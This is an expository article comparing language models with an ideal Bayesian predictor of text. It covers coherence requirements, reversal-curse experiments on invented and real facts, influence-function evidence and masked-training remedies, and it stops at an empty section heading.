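# Probabilistic inconsistencies of language models and the ideal Bayesian predictor

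## What an ideal Bayesian predictor of text would do

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and it can then score a sentence, predict how a document continues, or write a continuation by sampling from its predictions. Probability theory provides a standard for judging those predictions. A predictor that does not know who wrote a text, or in what circumstances, does best if it is Bayesian. A Bayesian predictor starts with a weight for each hypothesis about the source, updates the weights with each new word, and predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

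Real models depart from this standard in several ways. A model may name a celebrity's mother correctly but fail to name the celebrity when asked who the mother's child is. Its prediction can change when a list of examples is shuffled, even if their order carries no meaning. When asked separately for the chance of rain and the chance of no rain, it may give two numbers that do not add up to 100%. Researchers call all of these inconsistencies, but they are different kinds of failure, and some may not be failures at all, since people write inconsistent things and a perfect predictor of their writing would have to predict that. Telling these cases apart requires an exact definition of the ideal predictor.

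### Next-token prediction and log loss

Most language models are autoregressive. They treat a text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and work from left to right. After each token the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are never negative and always sum to 1, because the last step of the computation, the softmax function, turns any list of raw scores into such a list. Multiplying them along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

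q(x₁, …, xₙ) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A special end token marks where a document stops, so that texts of different lengths can share one distribution.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, to reduce its average log loss over the corpus. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, one bit if it was 1/2, about ten bits if it was 1/1000, and infinite if it was zero.

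Under this loss, no predictor does better on average than one that uses the true probabilities. Let p be the true distribution of the next token after some prefix, and q the model's. The model's average loss is −Σ p(x) log q(x), and a predictor that used p would average −Σ p(x) log p(x). The difference is Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), the KL divergence from p to q. Because the logarithm is concave, Σ p(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) is at most log Σ q(x), which is at most log 1 = 0. So the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, which means that probabilities more or less extreme than the true ones raise the model's average loss.

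### When the source is unknown

The "true distribution of the next token" needs some unpacking, because a corpus has many sources. Encyclopedia editors, novelists and people arguing on forums continue the same opening words differently. Write θ for a source and P(θ) for its share of the corpus. The probability of a text x is then a mixture, P(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x | θ), with the sum running over the sources. Dividing the mixture probability of a prefix plus one more token by that of the prefix alone gives

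P(next | prefix) = Σ P(θ | prefix) · P(next | prefix, θ)

This is the posterior predictive, the average of the sources' predictions weighted by each source's probability given the prefix. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive it as the predictor that minimises log loss on sequences from such a mixture. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the model, because the training sequences that begin with a given prefix already come from the sources with those probabilities.

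*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss et al., 2025) uses a mixture of two equally common coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. Suppose every document in a corpus records the tosses of one such coin as a string of H and T. The ideal predictor does the following.

| Tokens so far | Weight on the 80% coin | Probability that the next token is H |
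|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| H H | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| H H T | 0.80 | 0.68 |

In the second row, Bayes' rule gives the 80% coin a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, so the prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The third row is easier to see by counting. Out of a million documents, 320,000 from the 80% coin and 20,000 from the 20% coin begin H H. Of these 340,000, 260,000 continue with another H, which is 76%. A model therefore performs the Bayesian update just by matching the frequencies of what follows H H. The fourth row equals the second because each head adds log 4 to the log-odds of the 80% coin, log(p/(1−p)), and each tail subtracts the same amount.

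Over three tosses this predictor's average log loss is 2.76 bits. Always saying one half costs 3 bits, betting everything on the 80% coin costs 3.97, and a predictor told which coin it was facing would pay 2.17. The ideal predictor is not the best on every string. On H H T it pays 3.64 bits, more than the predictor that never moves from one half. Its guarantee is about averages, plus a limit on how badly it can do: as Ortega and colleagues note, its total extra loss against the true source is bounded by the prior weight of that source, because the mixture contains the source at that weight. With two equally likely coins the bound is one bit, however long the sequence. (Taking every computer program as a possible source, with more weight on shorter ones, gives Solomonoff induction, an idealised universal predictor.)

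Minimising log loss is equivalent to Bayesian prediction only under certain conditions. Ortega and colleagues assume that the true source is among the hypotheses. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) states that, with unlimited training data and a sufficiently expressive network, the match holds at every position and for every prefix. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) points out that log loss on a fixed sample is lowest for the sample's own empirical distribution, provided that the model can represent it. Such a model would recite its training documents and give zero probability to everything else. According to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a model would need prohibitively large training data to match the true distribution of text. Every actual model falls between these two extremes, and the theorem does not cover how it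 handles prefixes it has never met, which depends on how its architecture and training generalise.

### What coherence requires

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Four requirements of coherence matter for the cases researchers have tested.

- The chain rule lets a joint probability split into conditionals in either order: P(a, b) = P(a) · P(b | a) = P(b) · P(a | b).
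- Marginalisation recovers the probability of one thing by summing over whatever may accompany it: P(a) = Σ P(a, b), with the sum over b.
- Bayes' rule fixes how evidence d changes the probability of a hypothesis h: P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d).
- Invariance to order holds where the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information: P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z₍σ₁₎, …, z₍σₙ₎) for every reordering σ.

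A factorization is a joint probability written as a product of conditionals in a chosen order. By the chain rule, all factorizations of the same joint probability are equal. In the coin example, H H T has probability 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.235 and T H H has probability 0.5 × 0.32 × 0.5, both of which come to 0.08.

Unlike the other properties on the list, invariance to order is an assumption about the data, one that holds for coin tosses but not for sentences. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, connect it to the Bayesian picture through de Finetti's theorem. The theorem says that, under mild conditions, a sequence is exchangeable (invariant to order) exactly when it behaves like independent draws from a source with unknown parameters. They test a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property, which requires that, given the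 same data, predictions for the next item and for any later item agree.

### Where inconsistency can enter

An autoregressive model cannot violate the axioms of probability at the level of token strings. It gives one next-token distribution for each prefix, and these distributions cannot conflict because no two describe the same event. Multiplying them gives a joint distribution over strings. All other probabilities of strings, such as that of a document's first sentence given its second, follow from the joint distribution by summing and dividing, even if the sums are too large to compute. These probabilities therefore satisfy Bayes' rule.

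*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) shows that next-token probabilities can fail to define a distribution over finite texts, because some of the probability can go to sequences that never end. In one of the paper's toy models, finite strings receive only a third of the total probability. The paper also proves that this cannot happen to transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Models that do have this problem still define a valid distribution if infinite sequences count as outcomes.

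A language model's failure to recall a fact in reverse does not by itself violate the probability axioms. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" are different strings, and a valid distribution can make one common and the other very rare. Likewise, a model can give different chances of rain in answer to two prompts without violating the axioms. Showing that either case is inconsistent requires something beyond the distribution over strings.

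If a prompt contains coin tosses and a researcher has specified the possible coins and their prior weights, the Bayesian posterior gives a correct prediction to compare with the model's. A model that predicts differently after H H T than after T H H departs from that posterior. The model's distribution is still legitimate, and would suit a world in which the order of tosses mattered, as the order of many lists in human writing does. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure the departure by the model's expected excess log loss. When the data come from the Bayesian reference, this equals the KL divergence from the reference to the model, summed over the steps. A model can therefore violate order invariance on every prompt and still have an expected excess log loss of only a small fraction of a bit. Evidence that a model does not match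 the posterior exactly does little to settle whether its predictions are near-optimal.

A language model assigns probabilities to strings, so "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" compete for probability even though they report the same event. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, describe the usual remedy, which is to map each string to the event it reports and add up the probabilities. They also note that nobody has a principled way to decide which event "probably heads" belongs to. Within a single prompt, adding up probabilities this way always yields another valid distribution. But the model can give different answers to two prompts that mean the same thing, because it conditions on them as different strings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) therefore treats the prompt, including the formatting of the evidence and the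 order of its fields, as part of the experimental design. Requiring equal answers across paraphrases is reasonable, but the requirement comes from their meanings, and the training objective contains no term for it.

The last step is to read the model's probabilities as beliefs about the world. Wagner and Abend separate three distributions, again using a biased coin. A model that continues ordinary text about coin tosses reflects how often people write "heads". A model asked to predict the toss as accurately as possible should always name the likelier side, so it gives that side a probability near 1. The third distribution is the actual chance of each side, and they argue that the sound way to get it is to ask the model to state the probability. They use the distinction to explain why token probabilities tend to exceed the rate at which answers are correct. The distinction is hard to dispute,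 but the explanation is less secure, since an overconfident model would produce the same pattern.

### Learning in weights and learning in context

An ideal Bayesian predictor learns only by conditioning on what it has seen. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024) formalizes this for a learner that reads documents one after another. Its prediction of the next token depends on all the earlier documents and the tokens so far in the current one. The same sentence is evidence in either place, though possibly about different things. In an earlier document it bears on what is true and how people write, and in the current document it also bears on who is writing now.

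A language model learns from its training corpus and from its prompt in different ways. Training on the corpus changes the model's parameters, which is learning in weights. The prompt affects the computation of a single pass with the parameters fixed, which is learning in context. The argument that log loss leads to the posterior predictive concerns learning in context. It shows that a model trained on enough documents should use the beginning of a document as a Bayesian would, but not that a gradient step on one document changes the predictions for others as Bayesian conditioning on that document would.

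*When Thoughts Become Memory*, a preprint by Chlon and Huang (2026), puts the distinction in one notation. Let D be some new data and Q a question about them. Either a frozen model reads D as context and predicts Q, or developers fine-tune the model on D (continue its training on a small, chosen dataset) and then ask it Q without D as context. The true posterior predictive P(Q | D) is the same in both cases. The route with the smaller expected KL divergence from P(Q | D) saves more bits, and the extra saving equals the difference between the two divergences. An ideal predictor would have zero divergence on both routes.

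Actual models can respond very differently to the same facts in context and in fine-tuning data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash made-up facts about fictional celebrities both ways and tested recall in the reverse direction. It scored almost perfectly with the facts in context and close to zero after plain fine-tuning. The gap narrowed when the facts belonged to a larger set of related statements, so fine-tuning does not always generalize this poorly.

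Learning in context also has limits, even for an ideal predictor. Genewein and colleagues consider a predictor whose prior is uniform over all coin biases. Changing its weights can turn it into a predictor for the two-coin mixture above, but no sequence of tosses in the prompt can, because tosses narrow its posterior towards a single bias and the mixture requires two biases to remain plausible.

### Would the ideal predictor do this too?

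An ideal predictor of human text gives each continuation the probability with which people would write it, whether or not this makes its output truthful or consistent. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but uninformative answer about mirrors. In the model families of that time, the largest models were generally the least truthful. Larger models did better on control questions with the same syntax but no misconception behind them, which favours imitation of human errors over clumsy wording as the explanation. These models are long out of date, but the reasoning still applies.

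The same reasoning applies to changes of wording. A prompt is evidence about who is writing and for whom, and a Bayesian predictor should use that evidence. Wagner and Abend give a grammatical example. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good predictor gives "are" a probability close to how often it comes next in real text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the probability of "are" should approach 1, because a competent person would answer "are" every time. Researchers in an earlier study had interpreted such a gap as a defect in the models. Likewise, if people answer two phrasings of a survey question differently, a predictor that gave the same answer to both would predict people less accurately.

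For each reported inconsistency, we can therefore ask whether the ideal predictor would show it too. It seems that it would not show the reverse-recall failure. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) concede in *The Reversal Curse* that a model might have drawn the reverse conclusion and still not write it, since it predicts what people write. But people often state the same fact in both orders, so a predictor that had conditioned on a document containing "A is B" should give "B is A" a higher probability in other documents, at least higher than that of a random pairing.

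The ideal predictor should be given the same corpus as the model it is compared with. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the authors, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. An ideal predictor that had never read the date would also have to spread its probability over the calendar, so its sampled answers would vary too. The instruction should shift some probability towards admitting ignorance, however, so the missing data does not fully excuse the model. If the birthday appeared in thousands of documents, the same behaviour would be a failure.

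Comparing a language model with an ideal predictor given the same corpus separates the possible causes of a failure. If the ideal predictor would behave the same way, the cause is the data, because the text itself is inconsistent, one-sided or silent. The bad-luck mirror is one example. Another is a bias that Wagner and Abend cite, in which models describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. If the ideal predictor would behave differently, the next question is whether the failure would persist with unlimited text of the same kind and unlimited training. If it would, the cause is the architecture or the objective. This happens in the later stage of training, when developers reward a model for single good answers. Wagner and Abend observe that putting all the probability on the best-rewarded answer maximises such a reward. More training of this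 kind pushes the model further in that direction, limited only by a penalty for straying from the original model.

If a failure would shrink with more text, more parameters or more optimisation, its cause is finite training. Lin and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 multiplying 1241 by 123 and answering 14812, when the product is 152,643. They expected larger models to make fewer errors of that sort but to imitate misconceptions more, so the trend with size is a clue to the cause. The clue is imperfect because nobody can train on unlimited text, and a failure that holds steady over a hundredfold increase in size may still shrink with the next. Nor can anyone compute the ideal predictor of human writing, so for natural text researchers have to infer its predictions from arguments about what people write. They can compare a model with the ideal predictor exactly only when they have built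 the sources of the text themselves.

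## Facts learned in one order and not recalled in the other

Berglund and colleagues tested in 2023 whether a model that learns "A is B" from its training documents also learns "B is A". They used invented facts, because that is the simplest way to know what a model has read about a fact. The model did not learn the reverse, a failure they called the reversal curse. By their definition, a model shows the reversal curse if, after training on "A is B", it is prompted with B and gives A no more probability than it gives a random alternative of the same kind.

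### Invented celebrities and invented instructions

For the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote names and short descriptions of fictional people, and the researchers paired them at random. Daphne Barrington, for example, became the director of "A Journey Through Time". Each training document was one short statement of a fact. Thirty facts always had the name first, thirty always had the description first, and another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers included this last group so that a model could learn that statements in the collection can appear in either order. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 documents.

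The team fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on the collection. They then prompted each model with one half of a fact, using wordings that were not in the training set, and checked whether it gave the other half exactly. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
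| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. That does not explain the 0.0% beside it, because the answer there was a name.

A model could score zero and still have learned something, if training made the right name more likely but not likely enough to be the model's answer. The researchers therefore compared the natural log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set, using the description as the prompt. They found no statistically significant difference in any of twelve fine-tuning runs, three per model size. In eleven of the runs, the random names were slightly more likely. One run of the largest model averaged −10.47 for the right names and −10.28 for the random ones. Reverse accuracy also stayed at or near zero when the researchers changed the training settings,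 switched to Llama-1 models, or used a collection of 40,000 documents.

Another experiment trained Llama-1 models on instructions instead of facts. The instructions covered 1,100 question-answer pairs and put either the question first (answer this question with this answer) or the answer first (give this answer when you see this question). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included an example of the instruction being followed, with the question and then its answer. On the remaining 100, the models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% of the time when it had put the answer first.

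This is a clearer case than the celebrity example, because the training data showed that the instructions held. An ideal predictor that started with a uniform prior over how often the instructions hold would, after 1,000 out of 1,000 had held, assign probability 1001/1002 to the next one holding.

### Tom Cruise's mother

The paper's best-known example comes from a looser test. The researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each of those parents, and it named the celebrity 33% of the time. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the contrast on the same pairs is 100% against 33%.

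Several features of the test make the size of the gap uncertain. Because a parent may have other children, the researchers allowed ten tries per question and counted a single correct answer as success, which raises the reverse score. The prompt also included "I don't know" as an example answer, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about individuals. Either could have lowered the score, although Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same kind of gap. A figure caption in the paper gives the reverse score as 28% instead of 33%, without explanation.

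The larger problem is that the researchers did not know GPT-4's training data, so they could not tell how often it had read about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. An ideal predictor would probably also show some gap between the two directions, because "Jennifer Lawrence" nearly always means the actress, while many women are called Karen Lawrence and few of them have a famous daughter. Tom Cruise's mother is also a poor example because sources give her different names, and one author later agreed that they should have picked someone else. The celebrity scores suggest that the failure extends to real facts, but the main evidence for it comes from the invented facts.

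### Why an ideal predictor would reverse the fact

"B is A" follows logically from "A is B" when "is" means identity, but that alone gives a text predictor no reason to expect the reversed sentence. Berglund and colleagues argue statistically that a corpus stating that a certain name fits a certain description is more likely to contain the same statement in reverse order than one that pairs a name and a description at random. They call this intuitive and give no count, but it is hard to doubt, because writers vary their word order and often use both orders in one document. For example, a text that introduces Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space may well begin its next sentence with "As the first woman in space".

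A good predictor would have learned this regularity from its corpus and would apply it to new facts. The remaining premise is that training on a document should change a model's predictions in the same way that reading it would change the ideal predictor's. The log-loss argument does not guarantee this, because it covers only in-context learning.

The size of the expected effect is easy to work out. Take the prompt "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is", and suppose that 1,000 names are in the running, each with a probability of 0.001. The predictor has read that Daphne Barrington directed it. It need not be sure that the new sentence concerns the same fact, since another work could share the title or the writer could be mistaken. Suppose that it gives "same fact" a weight of only 10% and otherwise leaves all the names equal. Her probability becomes

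0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101

This is about a hundred times the starting value, a gain of 4.6 nats. Even a weight of 1% would give a gain of 2.4 nats. The gain would be larger with a larger pool of names.

In the twelve runs, the correct name's advantage over a random one ranged from −0.99 to +0.28 nats. The reported p-values imply a standard error between 0.5 and 1 nat in all but one run. A gain of 4.6 nats would have been easy to detect, and one of 2.4 nats would have shown in most runs. A weight of 0.1% would only double the probability, a gain of 0.7 nats that a single run could have missed. But giving so little weight to a sentence about the same film would mean disregarding nearly all the evidence in the training data about how people write.

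### Objections

Many readers of the online post in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues presented the paper objected that "is" seldom expresses identity. For example, "the apple is red" does not make "red is the apple" a likely sentence, and "H₂O is a molecule" does not make H₂O a good definition of a molecule. One commenter found ten different meanings in his last ten tweets that used the construction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) likewise argues that a reversal test is valid only if it asks for the inverse relation, such as "son" for "mother", and that simply swapping the two ends of a statement may test for reversals that a model should not make.

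The objection is right about the slogan but does not apply to the experiments, where each invented description picks out one person and the celebrity questions use the inverse relation. The argument also does not require A and B to be identical. As one author replied, a text in which A mothers B makes it more likely that other texts say B knows or likes A, so a link from B back to A would still improve prediction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments with facts from knowledge graphs (databases of entities and the relations between them). The experiments separate the effect of the order of the training text from the model's grasp of inverse relations, and the paper attributes the failures to the order.

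The absence of description-first sentences is evidence about the order in which a source states a fact, but it doesn't support a different name. If 20,000 people have said that A is B, and nobody has ever said that B is A, a careful reader might suspect a reason. Each name-first fact in the experiment came in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. If writers put the description first in 30% of cases, the probability of 30 name-first sentences would be 0.7³⁰, about 1 in 44,000. The ideal predictor would therefore conclude that the source of this fact rarely puts the description first. That lowers the probability of a sentence that *begins* with the description, but the test prompt has already begun with it. The predictor only has to predict the name, and no other name ever accompanied that description.

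The ideal predictor would favour the right name when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, however rarely anyone asks, because its probabilities are conditional on the question having been asked. Models that fail the question fall short of that standard. Some readers defended them on the ground that they predict what people write, and few people write about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. One commenter argued that reversed questions would turn up in the training data if they mattered in real text, and that a model loses nothing by failing them if they do not turn up. This plausibly explains why training leaves the failure in place, since rare prompts contribute little to the average log loss.

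Psychologists have repeatedly found that people also recall lists less well in reverse, and reciting the alphabet backwards is hard. One author guessed in the discussion that people, too, learn facts in one direction and come to know them in both by rehearsing them, as a student of Spanish repeats "casa, house, casa, house". But Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a score of zero.

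Human memory matters to a predictor of human text because it affects what people write. If most people asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son would say that they did not know, a perfect predictor of their answers would give that reply a high probability. This could account for some of GPT-4's failures. It cannot account for the results on invented celebrities, where the researchers compared the probabilities of the right name and a wrong one, because people's ignorance may make both names unlikely without making them equally likely.

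Many facts appear in both orders in a large corpus, which the paper gives as a reason why the failure may matter little in practice. This co-occurrence is consistent with the paper's argument, which depends on it, but it makes the failure harder to measure. A model that has read a fact both ways doesn't need to reverse it, so scores on well-known facts reveal little about whether it could. One author expected the failure to show with facts that few documents mention, such as recent scientific findings.

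### Does pretraining behave the same way?

The experiments on invented facts used fine-tuning, which is a short and artificial kind of training. Berglund and colleagues cite two lines of work that go beyond fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found that these models, too, failed completely to recall facts in the reverse order. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

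An influence function estimates how the log-probability of a chosen completion would change if the training set gained one more copy of a given text. Retraining the model for every candidate text would take too much computation, so the method combines the gradient of the completion's log-probability, the gradient of the candidate text's loss, and an approximation to the curvature of the training loss around the trained parameters. Influence functions address a question close to the Bayesian one of how much one more document should change a prediction.

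Grosse and colleagues started from the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", with only the name as the completion. The most influential training texts consistently had a phrase like "first President of the United States" before the name. They then wrote test sentences about an invented country, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a sentence preserved its influence as long as the name came last, but the influence fell sharply when the name came first. The remaining influence did not change when they deleted the part about the presidency, so it came only from the presence of the string "Zorald Pfaff". By this estimate, the reversed sentence had taught the model that the name exists, but not whose name it is. Sentences about an invented substance, Gleem, showed the same pattern.

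Order also mattered for translation. For a prompt with an English passage followed by its Mandarin version, the influential training texts mostly ran from English to Mandarin. Putting the Mandarin first in those texts typically cut their influence by a factor of ten or more. In one example that the paper prints in full, the influence fell only about fourfold, from 0.116 to 0.030, but a text with the Mandarin alone scored 0.020, so little of the remaining influence can come from the pairing. The objection about the meaning of "is" doesn't apply here, because a translation is evidence about both languages.

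These scores are estimates of small changes around the final parameters, and Grosse and colleagues warn that they may miss slower, nonlinear learning. A model might still learn to generalize across word order over a whole training run. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that the failure is caused only by fine-tuning on a few thousand synthetic sentences.

### Facts in the prompt and answers among options

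Language models can easily reverse a fact that is given in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models each invented fact in one order, along with three worked examples, and asked for it in the other. Every size of model scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one. Lampinen and colleagues also found that Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed facts better when they were in its context than when it had learned them through fine-tuning. An ideal predictor would show no such difference.

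The success in context does not show that a model has a general ability to relate descriptions to names. The prompt contained the fact immediately before the question, so a model could answer by copying the half that the question left out.

Offering a model the answer among alternatives is a harder test of what it has learned. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the same invented celebrities, then asked them open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range across the six models. Scores on the open questions measure how much of the correct answer's wording the reply contained, and chance on the multiple-choice questions is 25%.

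| Order in training | Open, same order | Open, reverse | Multiple choice, same order | Multiple choice, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 92–97% | 0–4% | 65–75% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 5–11% | 22–31% | 24–28% |

After training on facts stated name first, models that could not produce the name from the description could usually pick it out of four options. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models understand that the name and description belong together but have trouble recalling in the reverse direction. The models could also succeed without any link from description to name, because with four names on the page, they can recall each one's description in the trained direction and check which matches.

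The paper's data support this reading. When asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models started from a name in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the question. The reading also fits the lower row, where the description came first in training, so starting from the name recalled nothing useful. There the models scored near chance even on questions whose answers they could write out almost perfectly without the options. An ideal predictor that could write out the right answer would also choose it from a list with three wrong ones.

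### Models of 2025 and 2026

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models newer than GPT-3, Llama-1 and GPT-4, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the item mentioned second in the Wikipedia passage, and a reverse question asks for the item mentioned first. For example, if the passage mentions the band Oasis and then the club where it played its first gig, the reverse question gives the club and asks for the band.

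The researchers first checked that a model had stored the fact. They gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and counted the fact as stored if the model completed it, or answered a direct question about it in that context, in more than half of its gradable replies. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The researchers then asked about the stored facts without the passage and with thinking switched off, so that the models did not write out reasoning before answering. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse.

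The nine-point gap is far smaller than the total failure of 2023, but the two results measure different things. Nobody controlled what these models had read, and a Wikipedia fact may appear in both orders elsewhere on the web. The gap is what remains after any such repetition, so it does not show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has read in only one order. There is reason to doubt that it can, because Gemini 1.5 Flash had near-zero reverse recall after fine-tuning on facts that the researchers did control.

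The gap disappeared on multiple-choice questions, where nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one. The objection to the similar inference from the invented celebrities also applies here, because a model that sees a band's name among the answer options can recall where the band first played.

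Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 12 points on direct questions and by 19 on reverse ones, which shrank the difference between them from nine points to two. Readers of the 2023 paper had already found a cruder remedy, which was to tell GPT-4 to begin by listing celebrities and their mothers. It then usually found Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Thinking may help in a similar way. The model may write down candidate facts in the direction in which it learned them, and it can easily reverse them once they are in its context. Calderon and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they show that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that reasoning models had failed to recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts that the models had not stored. Thinking therefore seems mainly to retrieve facts that the models have already stored.

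A predictor that used everything it had read would gain nothing from such notes. Its probability for an answer is already the average over all the notes it might write, P(answer | question) = Σ P(notes | question) · P(answer | question, notes), and the notes contain no evidence from outside its training data. GPT-5 gained 19 points from writing notes, so its direct answers leave out information stored in its weights. An ideal predictor of human text, however, would also answer better after notes, because people answer better after thinking and a good imitation of them would reproduce the difference.

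Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also find, in *Thinking to Recall*, that thinking helps a model recall simple facts it otherwise cannot, even when the question needs no reasoning steps. But when the model invents a fact while thinking, its final answer is more likely to be false. If it writes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of the wrong celebrity, it can reverse that sentence as easily as a true one.

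## Why facts are not recalled in reverse, and what changes that

A model can recover a reversed fact by thinking when it answers, but this doesn't change its weights. Other researchers have changed how facts get into the weights, by altering the training objective, the network or the training text. Most of them use invented facts and keep the rest of the set-up roughly constant, so their results are the closest to controlled tests of what causes the failure. If a different objective restores reverse recall from the same text, the text did not cause the failure. When a remedy works only by showing the model the reversed fact, the model still falls short of the ideal predictor, which would not need to see it.

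### What left-to-right training leaves out

Take a training text of two tokens, x₁ followed by x₂. An autoregressive model's loss on it is

−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁)

A reversed question asks for p(x₁ | x₂), which is missing from this sum. By the chain rule, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) equals p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂), so a predictor with a single joint distribution over the two items would improve both products at once. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, point out that a network need not do so. It computes p(x₁ | x₂) from a different prompt, so a high value for the first product does not guarantee a high value for the second. They say a model suffers from the factorization curse if the product of its conditionals in some other order differs from the product in the training order. Left-to-right training covers only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders of a ten-token text.

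The derivation shows only that reverse recall is not guaranteed. Training on one order could still improve recall in the other if the network used the same parameters for both, so Kitouni and colleagues ran experiments.

In the simplest task, each item was a unique key paired with a unique value, both made of several tokens. The models trained on all the pairs and on some questions about them, then answered the remaining questions in both directions. A harder task used biographies of 10,000 invented people, and the models had to give a birth date from a name, or the name from the date.

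The alternative to left-to-right training was masked language modelling, which was used to train the older model BERT. It hides some of the tokens in a text and trains the network to predict them from the tokens on both sides. BERT-style training hides a fixed share of the tokens, such as 15%. If each token is hidden independently at that rate, a three-token name is completely hidden only 0.3% of the time, so the network nearly always sees part of the name it has to predict. Kitouni and colleagues instead drew a new rate each time, uniformly between 0 and 1, which raises the chance of hiding the whole name to 25%.

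| Training | Key to value | Value to key | Name to birth date | Birth date to name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Left to right, plus the same text with its tokens reversed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Masking at a uniformly random rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

Masking at a fixed rate did badly in both directions, with 21% accuracy on the keys and 22% on the values. The comparison is imperfect because each objective had a network suited to it, but Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results with one architecture for all the objectives. The text therefore contained enough information to answer the reversed questions, and the objectives differed in which tokens the model had to predict from which. On the biographies, the masked model's reverse accuracy kept rising long after its forward accuracy had reached 100%, so some of its remaining errors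 may come from limited training.

A model that reversed every relation would also make mistakes, since "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. A test for this used chains of three items, A, B and C, in which a model that treated every relation as symmetric could not tell whether A or C was the answer to a question about B. A left-to-right model that had also trained on unmarked copies with the entities swapped gave the wrong one of the two 44% of the time. Adding tokens to mark the swapped copies removed these errors, and the model trained with uniform-rate masking made none.

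The benefit is smaller on real prose. On questions about Wikipedia passages, a left-to-right model with 100 million parameters scored 14% forward and 4.3% backward. Uniform-rate masking raised the backward score to 7.9% but lowered the forward score to 11%. Mistral 7B, a larger pretrained model, scored 21% forward and 5.2% backward after fine-tuning on the passages, and its backward score was about the same before fine-tuning. Changing the objective helps here too, but a gain of under four points is far from enough to make facts in ordinary text available in both directions.

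### Training on reversed text

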